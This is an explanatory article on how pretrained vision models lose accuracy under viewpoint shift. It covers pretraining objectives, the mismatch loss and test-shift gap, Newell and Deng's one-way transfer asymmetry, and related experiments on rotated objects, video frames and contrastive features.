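# How pretrained vision models transfer when the viewpoint changes

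## Pretraining, fine-tuning and viewpoint shift

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs, for example, the name of an object or the next movement of a robot arm. Engineers usually pretrain the network on a large, general set of images, often without labels, and then adapt it to a specific task with a much smaller labelled set. This works well when the two sets look alike, but they often show objects from different viewpoints. Uploaded photographs of chairs mostly show them standing upright, while a ceiling camera sees a chair from above and a household robot may find one lying on its side. Such a difference in the camera's position or angle relative to what it sees is called a viewpoint shift. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the stage at which the shift enters, and it can be larger in one direction than in the other.

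### Pretraining and the two ways of using it

What a network learns in pretraining depends on its objective, the score that training tries to improve. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026), which tests what pretrained models record about the orientation of objects, describes the main objectives now in use. In supervised classification, the network predicts a label that a person gave the image. In self-distillation, one copy of the network learns to match the output of another copy that has seen a different crop of the same image. Masked reconstruction hides a large part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. Vision-language training, the method behind the widely used model CLIP, pairs each image with its caption. Almost none of these objectives gives the network information about which way an object is facing, and several reward it for ignoring changes that come with a change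 in pose.

A pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. To fine-tune the network, engineers add a new output layer and continue training the weights on labelled images from the task. In linear evaluation, they freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top. This layer can only compute weighted sums of the features, so its accuracy measures how well the existing features work for the task with such a simple layer. Fine-tuning can also produce features that the pretrained network lacked.

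Linear evaluation and fine-tuning can rank the same models differently. In *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, Newell and Deng (2020) compared several pretraining methods on synthetic images of ten kinds of object. On their hardest images, AMDIM, which matches altered versions of one picture, reached 74.5% under linear evaluation, while a method that has the network guess how far a picture has been rotated reached 32.9%. After fine-tuning, however, the rotation method consistently saved more labels than AMDIM. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) ran 18 methods on 19 tasks, mainly with 1,000 labelled examples each, and also concluded that linear evaluation leads to different conclusions from fine-tuning.

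A linear layer's accuracy also depends on where in the network it is attached. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) attached linear layers at successive depths of one pretrained model. The last layers worked well on data similar to the pretraining images, but middle layers became more useful as the data became less similar. After fine-tuning, this pattern disappeared and accuracy rose steadily towards the end of the network. Linear layers are usually attached to the last layer, so a poor score there may overstate what the pretrained model lacks.

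### Out of which distribution?

Statisticians treat a data set as a sample from a probability distribution over inputs x and labels y, which factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). Here p(x) describes which images occur, and p(y|x) describes which label belongs to a given image. Test data are out-of-distribution when their distribution differs from that of the training data. If only p(x) differs, the change is called covariate shift. A viewpoint shift in object recognition is normally a covariate shift, since a mug seen from above still has the label "mug".

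For a robot, a change in viewpoint may alter p(y|x), the correct action for a given image, as well as p(x), the distribution of images. Suppose a control program sees only camera pixels and someone knocks the camera a few degrees to the left. A cup in the middle of the picture is now in a different place relative to the arm, so the same pixels may call for a different movement. The exception is when the picture shows enough of the arm to work out the new geometry.

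With a pretrained model the phrase "out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous, because the model has met two training distributions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models whose scheme fits images equally well, therefore records between which stages each shift occurs. A compact notation does the same job. Let A(P, F, T) be the accuracy of a model after pretraining on data P and fine-tuning on data F, when the test images come from T. The test images are always new ones, even where T is the same kind of data as F. Two losses follow:

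- mismatch loss = A(F, F, F) − A(P, F, F)
- test-shift gap = A(P, F, F) − A(P, F, T)

The mismatch loss is the drop in performance from pretraining on a different kind of image from the one used for fine-tuning and testing. The test-shift gap is the drop from testing the fine-tuned model on images unlike its fine-tuning data. Their sum is A(F, F, F) − A(P, F, T), the difference in performance between a model that saw the fine-tuning kind of image throughout and one for which the kind of image changed after pretraining and again after fine-tuning.

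The mismatch loss matters when choosing which pretrained model to download, and the test-shift gap matters when deciding whether a finished model is safe to install behind a new camera. More labelled images should reduce the mismatch loss. Newell and Deng found that the benefit of pretraining shrank towards nothing as labelled images became plentiful, and where pretraining hardly helps, a mismatch in it is unlikely to do much harm. More labelled images may not close the test-shift gap, however, because a fine-tuning set with ten times as many upright chairs still includes no chair on its side.

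Transfer asymmetry concerns the mismatch loss alone. It is the difference between the loss in one direction and the loss in the other:

[A(F, F, F) − A(P, F, F)] − [A(P, P, P) − A(F, P, P)]

In a hypothetical example, P contains only frontal views and F contains views from all sides. A model trained only on F scores 90%, while one pretrained on P and fine-tuned on F scores 84%, a loss of 6 points. In the other direction, a model trained only on P scores 95%, while one pretrained on F and fine-tuned on P scores 94%, a loss of 1 point. The asymmetry is the difference between these losses, 5 points. Comparing 84% with 94% directly gives 10 points because it includes the 5-point gap between the two baselines, which arises because views from all sides are harder to classify whatever the pretraining.

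*Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026), a study of medical scans, repeats the accepted view that accuracy falls as the task's images move further from the pretraining images. This is a reasonable rule of thumb. But if accuracy fell more when transferring from one viewpoint to another than in the reverse direction, distance alone could not explain the difference, because it is the same both ways.

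### What published figures measure

Most published figures are test-shift gaps. The language-model review classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that most had the shift between training (or fine-tuning) data and test data, while far fewer had it between pretraining and the later stage. The review suggests this is partly because each new P requires another pretraining run.

Large vision studies often test fine-tuned networks on shifted data without varying the pretraining data. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted data sets. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The study is a very thorough test of the test-shift gap, but it cannot be used to calculate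 mismatch loss because P never changes to match F. On some pairs, models with nearly equal accuracy on the familiar data differed widely in accuracy on the shifted data, so A(P, F, F) does not always predict A(P, F, T).

The mismatch loss is also hard to measure because its baseline, A(F, F, F), requires pretraining on the task's own kind of image, and a fair comparison needs as many images in that run as in the run on P. Newell and Deng could match the amounts because they rendered their own images (the next section covers their transfer experiment). With real data, the amounts usually differ. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) compared models pretrained on natural photographs, chest X-rays, chest CT scans and retinal scans on the task of reading chest X-rays. Pretraining on closely matching images helped, but pretraining on a different type of medical image could do worse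 than pretraining on ImageNet, which is not medical but is much larger. Both similarity and quantity therefore mattered. The study also tested its fine-tuned models at the hospital site that supplied the fine-tuning data and at other sites, so it is one of the few to examine both kinds of shift.

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) trained eleven pretrained models on objects in a canonical setting, where each factor takes the value that dominates the training data, and tested them with one factor changed at a time. Average accuracy in the canonical setting was 72.26% with linear evaluation and 82.71% with fine-tuning. The average gap between this accuracy and accuracy on the changed images grew slightly, from 19.75 to 20.37 points, and they concluded that fine-tuning hurts robustness. But subtracting the gaps gives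 about 52.5% accuracy on the changed images with linear evaluation and 62.3% with fine-tuning. The gap widened because fine-tuning improved accuracy on both sets of images, but slightly more on the canonical ones.

Fine-tuning can make CLIP less accurate on images that differ from its fine-tuning data. In a comparison in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 77.60% to 65.60%. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues for the usual explanation, that training all the weights can distort the pretrained features. Readers need both accuracies because the gap between them can widen even when accuracy on the shifted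 images does not fall.

### The angle between two orientations

For a single object, viewpoint has a natural unit. A rotation matrix R, a three-by-three table of numbers, describes how to turn an object from a reference position to the orientation in the picture. Given two orientations R₁ and R₂, the product R₁ᵀR₂ is the one rotation that leads from the first to the second (the raised T stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns and, for a rotation, reverses it). The angle of that rotation is

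angle = arccos((tr(R₁ᵀR₂) − 1) / 2)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the three numbers on the diagonal. The formula works because a rotation by an angle θ about any axis has trace 1 + 2 cos θ.

The matrix for a quarter turn about the vertical axis has rows (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The cosine of the rotation angle is then (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes the angle 90 degrees. If the object has not rotated, the trace is 3 and the angle is 0. A half turn has trace −1 and angle 180 degrees, the largest possible.

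Symmetric objects need a correction, since a square table, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Yeasmin and colleagues take the smallest angle over all the orientations that look alike, so a quarter turn of the table counts as 0 degrees. They count a match as a severe error if it is off by more than 90 degrees.

However, the angle of a rotation does not specify its axis. A chair rotated 90 degrees about the vertical still shows its legs, seat and back in profile, but if it is tipped 90 degrees towards the camera, the seat may hide most of the rest. Newell and Deng chose the standard orientation for their objects to avoid ambiguous views from overhead or head-on, and rotations away from it by the same angle need not be equally hard.

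### Turned objects, moved cameras and first-person video

Newell and Deng's images vary viewpoint by rotating objects that float in empty space, with random rotations clustered around the standard orientation. Rotating an object looks the same as moving the camera around it if the object is alone in the picture and the light moves with the camera. In a room with a fixed lamp, the resulting images differ. Rotating the object brings other faces into the light and leaves the background unchanged, while moving the camera changes the background as well.

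Rotating a camera in place shifts the scene across the frame but doesn't reveal new sides of objects. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, a test of robot control in simulated kitchens, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the direction of an external camera by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees and left the scene unchanged. Turning the camera by 10 degrees in this way is very different from rotating an object by 10 degrees, which changes the side that faces the camera.

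The change from third-person (exocentric) to first-person (egocentric) video is larger still, and no single angle describes it. It affects what is in the picture as well as the viewing direction. A head-mounted camera moves whenever the head does. It shows the wearer's hands and whatever they hold at close range, but usually not their face or most of their body.

### Why a ranking of shifts depends on the ranges

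In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, fine-tuned models lost 50 points on average when pose changed and 3 when the colour of the light changed. These figures depend on the ranges chosen, so they do not establish whether viewpoint generally does more harm than lighting or background. Each of these factors took 101 evenly spaced values, but there is no common scale for comparing a degree of rotation with a change of hue. If the objects had turned by no more than five degrees, the order might have been different.

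Wang and colleagues warn that the same severity level does not mean a physically equal disturbance for lighting and camera angle. Across their levels, the light dims to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of its normal strength, while the camera turns by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated robot benchmark, success stayed between 90% and 100% under lighting changes that included a 500-fold range of intensity, but it depended on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position. That result is informative about those robots, but it compares a huge range of light intensity with a small range of camera positions.

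Even for lighting alone, the size of a change depends on where it is measured. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) cut the light around a real robot arm by a factor of 11.5, and four control programs went from 20 successes in 40 attempts to 19. The image from the front camera was only 3% darker. Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which most likely compensated for the dimmer light, though Cowling did not run the test with exposure locked. He suggests that this may partly explain why lighting was among the most damaging changes in one simulated benchmark but among the easier ones in a study on a real robot. A simulator can darken the image directly, while a real camera adjusts before the image reaches the program.

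Different kinds of shift could be put on a common scale by measuring how much they change a network's features. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) measured how far the statistics of a network's features moved under 95 combinations of image corruption and severity, and the distances generally grew with severity. Such a measure can compare blur with brightness, and in principle with rotation too. But the results depend on the network, and if its features barely change with lighting, every lighting change will look small. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* used a simpler proxy and ordered its data sets by accuracy after fine-tuning. That works for sorting data sets, but it would be circular to use it to find out which shifts reduce accuracy the most.

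Ranking viewpoint and lighting changes by how much they reduce performance is more informative when the tested ranges match the conditions where the model will be used. For example, if a warehouse camera may slip by five degrees and the light there varies threefold over a day, the performance drops over those two ranges can be compared for that warehouse. The order may be different in another warehouse.

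## Pretraining on one view and fine-tuning on many

The claim that a viewpoint mismatch lowers accuracy more in one direction than in the other comes from an appendix of Newell and Deng's study of self-supervised pretraining. They pretrained networks on one version of a synthetic dataset and fine-tuned them on another. Accuracy dropped most consistently when the pretraining images showed objects from a single view and the fine-tuning images showed them from many. How much this result supports a general rule depends on how they made the images, which pretraining method they used and what they compared the accuracy with.

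### The images and the pretraining methods

Newell and Deng rendered 3D models from ShapeNet, a public collection, in ten classes: airplane, bench, cabinet, car, chair, lamp, sofa, table, watercraft and motorcycle. Each classification image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one centred object at a fixed distance and a standard size. They used 80% of the models for training and kept the rest for validation and testing, so every test image showed an object new to the network.

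They could set each of four factors to an easier or a harder version:

- **Texture:** surfaces have a flat colour, or a pattern taken from a collection of photographed textures.
- **Colour:** each class has its own typical hue, or colours are random and give no clue to the class.
- **Viewpoint:** every object has the same fixed orientation, or a random rotation drawn from a normal distribution centred on that orientation.
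- **Lighting:** the single light source stays in one place, or its position is random.

A four-letter code records the settings, with a dash in place of a letter where the easier version is used. The dataset -C-L has random colours and random lighting but flat surfaces and a fixed view. The dataset -CVL is the same except that its views are random.

The paper describes the range of rotations only as large enough to include many extreme viewpoints. In Newell and Deng's pose-estimation task, the network predicts whether the top of an object faces up, forwards, backwards, left or right, and the images are divided evenly among the five answers. Many objects must therefore have been tipped over, as well as turned about the vertical axis.

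The study tested four pretraining methods, including AMDIM and rotation prediction, which the previous section described. The other two are the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it, and Contrastive Multiview Coding (CMC). CMC separates an image's brightness from its colour and passes each part through its own half of the network. Training makes the two sets of features similar when they come from the same image and different when they don't. The "views" in CMC are these colour channels, and the camera angle is the same in both.

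Newell and Deng compared the methods after fine-tuning by calculating how many labels each one saves. If a pretrained network reaches some accuracy with n labels, and a network trained from scratch needs m labels to reach it, the utility of pretraining is m/n − 1. For example, if the pretrained network needs 100 labels and the network trained from scratch needs 500, the utility is 4.

Adding viewpoint changes to the images raised the utility of AMDIM and lowered that of CMC. Newell and Deng suggest this is because AMDIM also matches features of small patches in intermediate layers. When an object turns, a wheel or a chair leg changes less than the arrangement of all the parts, so features of small patches may also change less.

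### The cross-dataset test

Newell and Deng tested transfer only with AMDIM. They pretrained the network on one version of the dataset, fine-tuned it to classify objects in another, and averaged the change in accuracy over fine-tuning sets of 250 to 4,000 labelled images (25 to 400 for each of the ten classes). Exposure to viewpoint changes appeared to affect accuracy more than any other factor. After they accounted for the other factors, accuracy dropped most consistently when the network was pretrained on fixed views and fine-tuned on varied ones.

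"Most consistent" means that the drop recurred across pairs of datasets, not that it was the largest. Newell and Deng present the results in a figure, and neither the caption nor the text gives the value of any cell. The text also doesn't describe the opposite direction, from varied views to a fixed view. Newell and Deng single out one corner of the figure, which implies that the drop in the opposite direction was smaller or less consistent.

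The caption and text also don't give the baseline for the change in accuracy. The two likely baselines are a network pretrained on the same version as the fine-tuning data and a network trained from scratch. With the first, each cell shows the mismatch loss, A(F, F, F) − A(P, F, F), with the sign reversed. With the second, each cell shows how much pretraining on P helped, and a negative value would mean that pretraining lowered accuracy.

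A reader with the cell values could calculate the mismatch loss in both cases. If the baseline is a network trained from scratch, with accuracy S(F) on F, the cell for matched pretraining is A(F, F, F) − S(F) and the cell for mismatched pretraining is A(P, F, F) − S(F). Subtracting the second from the first cancels S(F) and leaves the mismatch loss. The cell values would therefore be enough to calculate the transfer asymmetry without knowing the baseline, but the published text shows only its direction.

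### Accuracy with and without viewpoint changes

Newell and Deng give exact figures for a different test, linear evaluation within a single dataset, where the pretraining, labelled and test images all have the same settings. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three datasets with random colours and flat surfaces. "Supervised" means ordinary training with labels.

| Training method | Fixed light, fixed view (-C--) | Random light, fixed view (-C-L) | Random light, random view (-CVL) |
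|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 96.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| AMDIM | 94.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| CMC | 88.9 | 87.5 | 72.5 |
| VAE | 63.8 | 51.0 | 35.7 |
| Rotation | 30.0 | 39.7 | 30.6 |

Adding random views lowered the score for supervised training by 1.7 points, from 93.8% to 92.1%, while AMDIM fell by 12.4 points and CMC by 15. Random lighting had a much smaller effect on AMDIM and CMC, which fell by 5.1 and 1.4 points, but it lowered the supervised score slightly more than random views did. The true effect of random views may be larger, because the datasets with varied views contain twice as many images.

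The supervised result shows that the varied images are not simply too hard for the network. A likely reason for the difference is that labels connect the views. A chair seen from the front and a chair seen from behind have the same label, so training pushes the network to treat them alike. AMDIM compares two altered versions of one picture, both from the same angle, and CMC compares the colour channels of one picture. Neither method gives the network direct information that two views show the same kind of object.

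AMDIM's 12.4-point drop is also the difference between the baselines for the two directions of transfer between -C-L and -CVL under linear evaluation. Comparing raw accuracies in the two directions would therefore overstate the asymmetry by 12.4 points.

### Overlap as an explanation

The drop may come from how Newell and Deng sampled viewpoints, though they don't explain it themselves. The random views are centred on the fixed view and include it. A network pretrained on the varied images has therefore seen many pictures close to the fixed view, while a network pretrained on the fixed view has never seen the back of a car or the underside of a table.

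As an invented example, suppose objects turn about one axis only, and their angles are normally distributed around the fixed view with a standard deviation of 40 degrees. If pretraining on an orientation prepares a network for everything within 10 degrees of it, fixed-view pretraining covers only about 20% of the varied images, while varied-view pretraining covers all of the fixed-view images.

Coverage can explain a loss that occurs in only one direction because, unlike the angle between two views, it depends on which views are used for pretraining and which for fine-tuning. It also explains why having few labels makes the problem worse. With 250 labelled images, each class has 25, and about 20 of those would show views that pretraining did not cover. Fine-tuning would have to teach the network what a chair looks like from all the remaining angles with those 20 images, compared with about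 320 if there were 4,000 labels.

The overlap is smaller when objects can turn about three axes. If each axis varies independently with the same 40-degree spread, about 0.4% of the views fall within 10 degrees of the fixed one. Newell and Deng rendered 480,000 single-object images for each dataset with varied views and held out 15%, so pretraining used about 408,000. On these assumptions, some 1,700 images would be within 10 degrees of the fixed view, or 170 per class. That may still be enough. Networks also probably generalise further than 10 degrees, and about 20% of the views would lie within 40 degrees.

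Overlap alone doesn't explain why viewpoint stood out from the other factors. Random lighting probably includes positions near the fixed one, and random colours include each class's typical hue, so both should also produce a one-way loss. The explanation works only if a new view changes the network's features more than a new light position does. The linear evaluation results for AMDIM and CMC fit this assumption.

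Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that pretraining adds less accuracy on easy tasks, so a mismatch can remove less. Newell and Deng found that pretraining helped more on more difficult versions of the data. In an invented example, a network trained from scratch on fixed views scores 90%, compared with 92% after matched pretraining and 91% after mismatched pretraining. On varied views, the corresponding scores are 60%, 75% and 66%. The mismatch loses 1 point on fixed views and 9 points on varied views, an asymmetry of 8 points. But it removes similar shares of the benefit of matched pretraining: half on fixed views (1 of 2 points) and 60% on varied views (9 of 15).

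An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by removing all views near the fixed one from the varied pretraining set. If the loss is small because the pretraining views overlap with the fixed one, the network should then do worse after fine-tuning on the fixed view. If the loss is small only because the task is easy, removing those views should make little difference.

The closest available result comes from scene change detection, in which a network compares two pictures of the same place and marks what has changed. *Leveraging Geometric Priors for Unaligned Scene Change Detection* (2025) trained detectors only on pairs of pictures with a large difference in viewpoint. Their performance dropped significantly on pairs with a small difference and on aligned pairs with none. Training on harder cases was therefore not enough for easier ones that were missing from training, as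 the overlap explanation predicts. However, the experiment changed the viewpoint difference at test time, not the pretraining data. Training on large differences also gave no clear advantage on large differences, which the overlap explanation would not predict.

### Image counts, network size and pretraining method

Newell and Deng rendered 240,000 images for each single-object dataset with a fixed view and 480,000 for each one with varied views. The transfer test therefore changed the amount of pretraining data along with the viewpoint, which would exaggerate the asymmetry. Suppose doubling the number of pretraining images raises accuracy by c points. A network pretrained on the fixed view and fine-tuned on varied views had half as many pretraining images as its matched baseline, so its measured loss in accuracy is c points too large. A network transferred in the opposite direction had twice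 as many as its baseline, so its loss is c points too small. The difference between the two losses is then 2c points too large.

There is some evidence that c is small. In another appendix experiment, Newell and Deng pretrained CMC with an eighth of the unlabelled images, or for half the usual time, and found either no effect or a modest adverse one. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work* (2022) found that halving a much larger pretraining set, from 1 million images to 500,000, reduced accuracy on later classification tasks by 1–2%. If c were also 1 or 2 points here, the asymmetry would be overstated by 2 to 4 points. That could matter if the true asymmetry is only a few points, and Newell and Deng do not give its size. Another limitation is that their test of image counts used CMC, while the transfer test used AMDIM.

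Using a single pretraining method is a more serious limit. When Newell and Deng added viewpoint changes to the images, the effects on AMDIM and CMC were opposite, so the transfer test might give quite different results with CMC. The four methods they tested also did not include self-distillation, masked reconstruction or training with captions, which current vision models use.

The networks were also small by current standards. They were ResNet9, which is quick to train, and ResNet50, which has about 23.5 million weights. The larger network always benefited more from pretraining, partly because it did worse than the smaller one when it had few labels and no pretraining. Because larger networks depend more on pretraining, they might also lose more from a mismatch. But current models are usually pretrained on photographs from many sources, which rarely show a class from exactly one angle, so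 an engineer choosing between real pretrained models is unlikely to find such a clean contrast between one orientation and a wide spread.

No one appears to have published a replication of the two-way test with modern models. Repeating it should take little work or computing power, since Newell and Deng published their code and some of the rendered datasets, and ran the experiments on a consumer graphics card. A replication with equal image counts and several pretraining methods would settle much of what the original leaves open.

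### Results from other datasets

Other experiments confirm that networks need to see varied views at some stage of training, but most of them measure the effect of changing the viewpoint between training and testing. *RotationNet* (2016) describes a network that classifies 3D objects from pictures taken at predefined viewpoints. After training on aligned ShapeNet models from 55 categories, it classified 90% of aligned test models correctly but only 38% of randomly rotated ones. Training on rotated models raised accuracy on rotated test models to 73%, closing 35 points of the 52-point gap. The remaining 17 points reflect how much harder the rotated models are to classify. The experiment did not include training on rotated models and testing on aligned ones.

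In *A New Benchmark*, Tang and Jia (2023) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ten ShapeNet classes, restricting one property of the training images at a time. Accuracy was 87.63% when every property varied. Fixing the camera in one of four places reduced it to between 24.60% and 33.79%, while fixing the light or narrowing its range left it between 86.48% and 87.12%. The test images varied in every property, so the networks trained with a fixed camera had to recognise objects from angles they had never seen. However, the camera's full range was wider than the light's. The camera could be anywhere around the object, including below it, while the light stayed within a limited band of heights. The networks also had no pretraining, so the results can't show how much of the lost accuracy fine-tuning would have recovered.

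More recent work on paintings starts from a pretrained network. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) placed catalogue images of paintings in simulated museum rooms and rendered each one from five angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. They then trained networks to match visitors' photographs with the right painting, and measured performance with a form of average precision that rewards correct matches made with high confidence. With the same number of training images, the renders gave a score of 73.47, against 67.18 for the museum's studio photographs. Reducing the five angles to one frontal view removed most of the improvement. Only the fine-tuning images changed, not the pretrained weights, so this study also doesn't test the effect of a mismatch in pretraining.

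Viewpoint still affects current pretrained models. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested several of them, including CLIP and the self-distilled model DINOv3, on segmenting objects in views at increasing distances from a reference view. Performance typically declined as the distance grew, even for the best models. This decline makes a mismatch loss plausible for these models, but it doesn't show that the loss would be larger in one direction than the other.

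*Task2Sim* (2021) trained a system to choose synthetic pretraining images for each later task and rewarded it according to the resulting accuracy on that task. One of its eight on/off settings controlled whether objects appeared in multiple poses or only in a canonical one, so the best amount of pose variety could vary by task. The study does not provide the paired comparison needed to measure transfer asymmetry, in which two datasets swap pretraining and fine-tuning roles.

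Research on 3D data offers apparent counter-evidence, but "single-view" has a different meaning there. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of 3D Features on any Point-Cloud* (2021) found that networks pretrained on single depth maps, each taken from one camera position, transferred about as well as networks pretrained on whole scenes assembled from many depth maps. The scenes were built from the same depth maps as the single-view examples, so both sets contained the same wide range of camera positions, whereas Newell and Deng's fixed-view dataset contained only one orientation.

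*Randomized 3D Scene Generation for Generalizable Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2023) is harder to reconcile with a simple rule that pretraining views should match fine-tuning views. Networks pretrained on single-view 3D data did worse than those pretrained on multi-view data at detecting objects in SUN RGB-D, where each scene comes from one camera position, but significantly better on ScanNet, where scenes combine many camera positions. The mismatched pretraining therefore worked better on both datasets. The paper calls the ScanNet result counter-intuitive and says the reason is not fully understood. It suggests that a gap between pretraining and fine-tuning data matters little because the two tasks are so different. That may hold for some kinds of pretraining, so Newell and Deng's finding may not extend to every method.

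### Learning from objects turned by hand

Partial support comes from a study of how infants might learn to see. Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, used Toybox, a set of videos in which people wearing a head-mounted camera turn toys and household objects in their hands. Toybox contains 360 objects in 12 categories, and most of its rotation videos show sides that ordinary photographs leave out. (Transfer between first-person and third-person video is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

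They pretrained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, a contrastive method. SimCLR takes pairs of images that should have similar features, called positive pairs, and treats all other images in the batch as negatives. For a positive pair i and j, the loss is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two images' features, the sum runs over every image k in the batch other than i, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive pair has a similarity of 0.8, and there are two negatives with a similarity of 0.2 each. The fraction is then about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If the positive pair were no more similar than the negatives, the fraction would be one third and the loss would rise to 1.10. Training lowers the loss by pulling the features of positive pairs together and pushing the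 others apart.

Sanyal and colleagues changed only the choice of positive pairs. The standard version paired two altered copies of one video frame. Another version paired two different frames of the same video, which usually showed the object from two angles. They then froze the network and used linear evaluation on objects it had not seen. The standard version reached 46.54% accuracy, and the version with different frames reached 73.83%, about the same as supervised training at 73.57%.

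Small differences in angle were enough to improve the result. A second experiment used more closely spaced frames. Pairing frames 0.67 seconds apart, an average turn of about 12 degrees, gave 74.05%, compared with 48.94% for pairing altered copies of one frame. Perhaps the network links distant views through a chain of neighbouring ones, so that it associates the front of a toy with its back even though the two are never paired.

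The benefit carried over to other image collections. Accuracy rose from 28.91% to 38.96% on CORe50, which shows objects from several viewpoints, and from 49.49% to 60.37% on photographs of the same 12 categories from two standard collections. Learning to match unusual views therefore did not make the features worse for ordinary photographs, which fits the idea that pretraining on many views is fairly safe for a task with mostly canonical ones. But Sanyal and colleagues did not pretrain a comparison network on canonical views, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by pretraining on many views instead. They also did no fine-tuning, and their Toybox accuracies come from only three test objects per category and two training runs per setting.

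The result also complicates the overlap explanation. Both versions of SimCLR trained on the same images, and so covered the same viewpoints, yet their accuracies differed by 27 points. Coverage may be necessary for good features, but under linear evaluation it was far from sufficient. The network also needed a training signal to treat different views of an object alike. AMDIM, like the weaker version of SimCLR, compares altered copies of a single picture. In Newell and Deng's transfer test, the labels used in fine-tuning could supply that signal, and pretraining on varied views may have helped by giving the network features for more sides of each object.

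*Deep Learning for Single-View Instance Recognition* (2015) pretrained networks on pictures of objects from many viewpoints, then trained them on a dataset with a single view of each object. Pretraining the networks to give every view of an object the same label improved accuracy on the final task. Pretraining them on the same pictures to tell the poses apart lowered accuracy significantly below that of a network without the multi-view stage.

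## What pretrained features record about viewpoint

The single-view recognition study at the end of the last section used the same pictures for two pretraining tasks, and only the task that gave every view of an object the same label helped. The viewpoint information a network retains therefore depends on its objective as well as its images. Most current models are pretrained with one of four kinds of objective, and a change of viewpoint has a different effect under each.

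### How each objective treats a turned object

Supervised classification has the most direct effect, because a shared label pushes the network to treat different views alike. This only works for views in the training set. If the training set has no photos of cars from below, for example, no label connects that view to the others.

Captions have a similar but weaker effect. CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs from the web, and people who upload a picture of a parked car seldom write which way it faces. Pictures taken from many angles therefore have similar captions. When a caption does mention a rear view, recording the car's orientation helps the network match the picture to the caption.

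Masked reconstruction requires more spatial detail. If the mask covers one leg of a chair, the network needs features that show where the seat is and the angle of the other legs. MAE reconstructs the raw pixels. BEiT predicts visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Yeasmin and colleagues explain that this target is more abstract but loses some pixel detail. EVA-02 also masks patches but reconstructs the features of a frozen CLIP model.

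Contrastive methods such as SimCLR, and the self-distillation used in DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, train a model to produce matching features for two altered crops of one image. This can teach invariance, meaning that features stay the same when the image changes, but only to changes that occur between the two crops.

### Why two crops are not two views

A photograph is taken from one position, and a crop keeps part of that photograph. If a mug's handle was hidden behind the mug, no crop can show it. Enlarging an off-centre crop is roughly like turning the camera in place and zooming in, which reveals no new side of the object. Changing the colours or blurring the picture doesn't reveal one either.

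Mirror flips, which most crop-matching methods also use, are a partial exception. The left and right sides of a car are nearly mirror images, so flipping a photograph taken from the front left gives approximately the view from the front right. However, a flip can't turn a front view into a rear view.

Two crops of a picture differ in which parts of the object they include. In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) argued that training on such crops teaches a network to tolerate occlusion, because a crop covering as little as 20% of the picture resembles an object partly hidden behind something else. They compared networks trained with MoCo v2 and PIRL, two leading contrastive methods at the time, with a network trained with labels. All three were trained on ImageNet.

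Their measure treats each feature as either on or off. They set the threshold so that the feature is on for the same fraction of images as belong to one class, then counted how often it stayed on while one property of the object changed. They averaged the scores of the ten most consistent features for each class and expressed the result as a percentage of the maximum. The viewpoint test used photographs of 1,000 objects on a turntable.

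| What changes | Supervised | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Object within a category, same viewpoint | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive networks scored higher than the supervised one only on occlusion, as the argument predicts. On viewpoint they scored about 4 points lower, so they were still useful there. Only the viewpoint and light-direction rows use the same image collection, so scores from any other pair of rows aren't directly comparable.

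Purushwalkam and Gupta also trained MoCo v2 on video, using pairs that do show different views. The paired frames were at least 40 frames apart, so the object or the camera had time to move. The viewpoint score rose from 81.6 with ordinary crop pairs to 83.9 with frame pairs, and to 85.0 when the network also matched regions tracked from one frame to the other. ImageNet accuracy under linear evaluation fell from 30.33% to 29.34% with frame pairs, so better viewpoint invariance was not enough to improve object classification. Adding tracked regions raised accuracy to 36.51%. Sanyal and colleagues got a much larger benefit from pairing video frames, perhaps because each of their videos showed a single object held in the hand.

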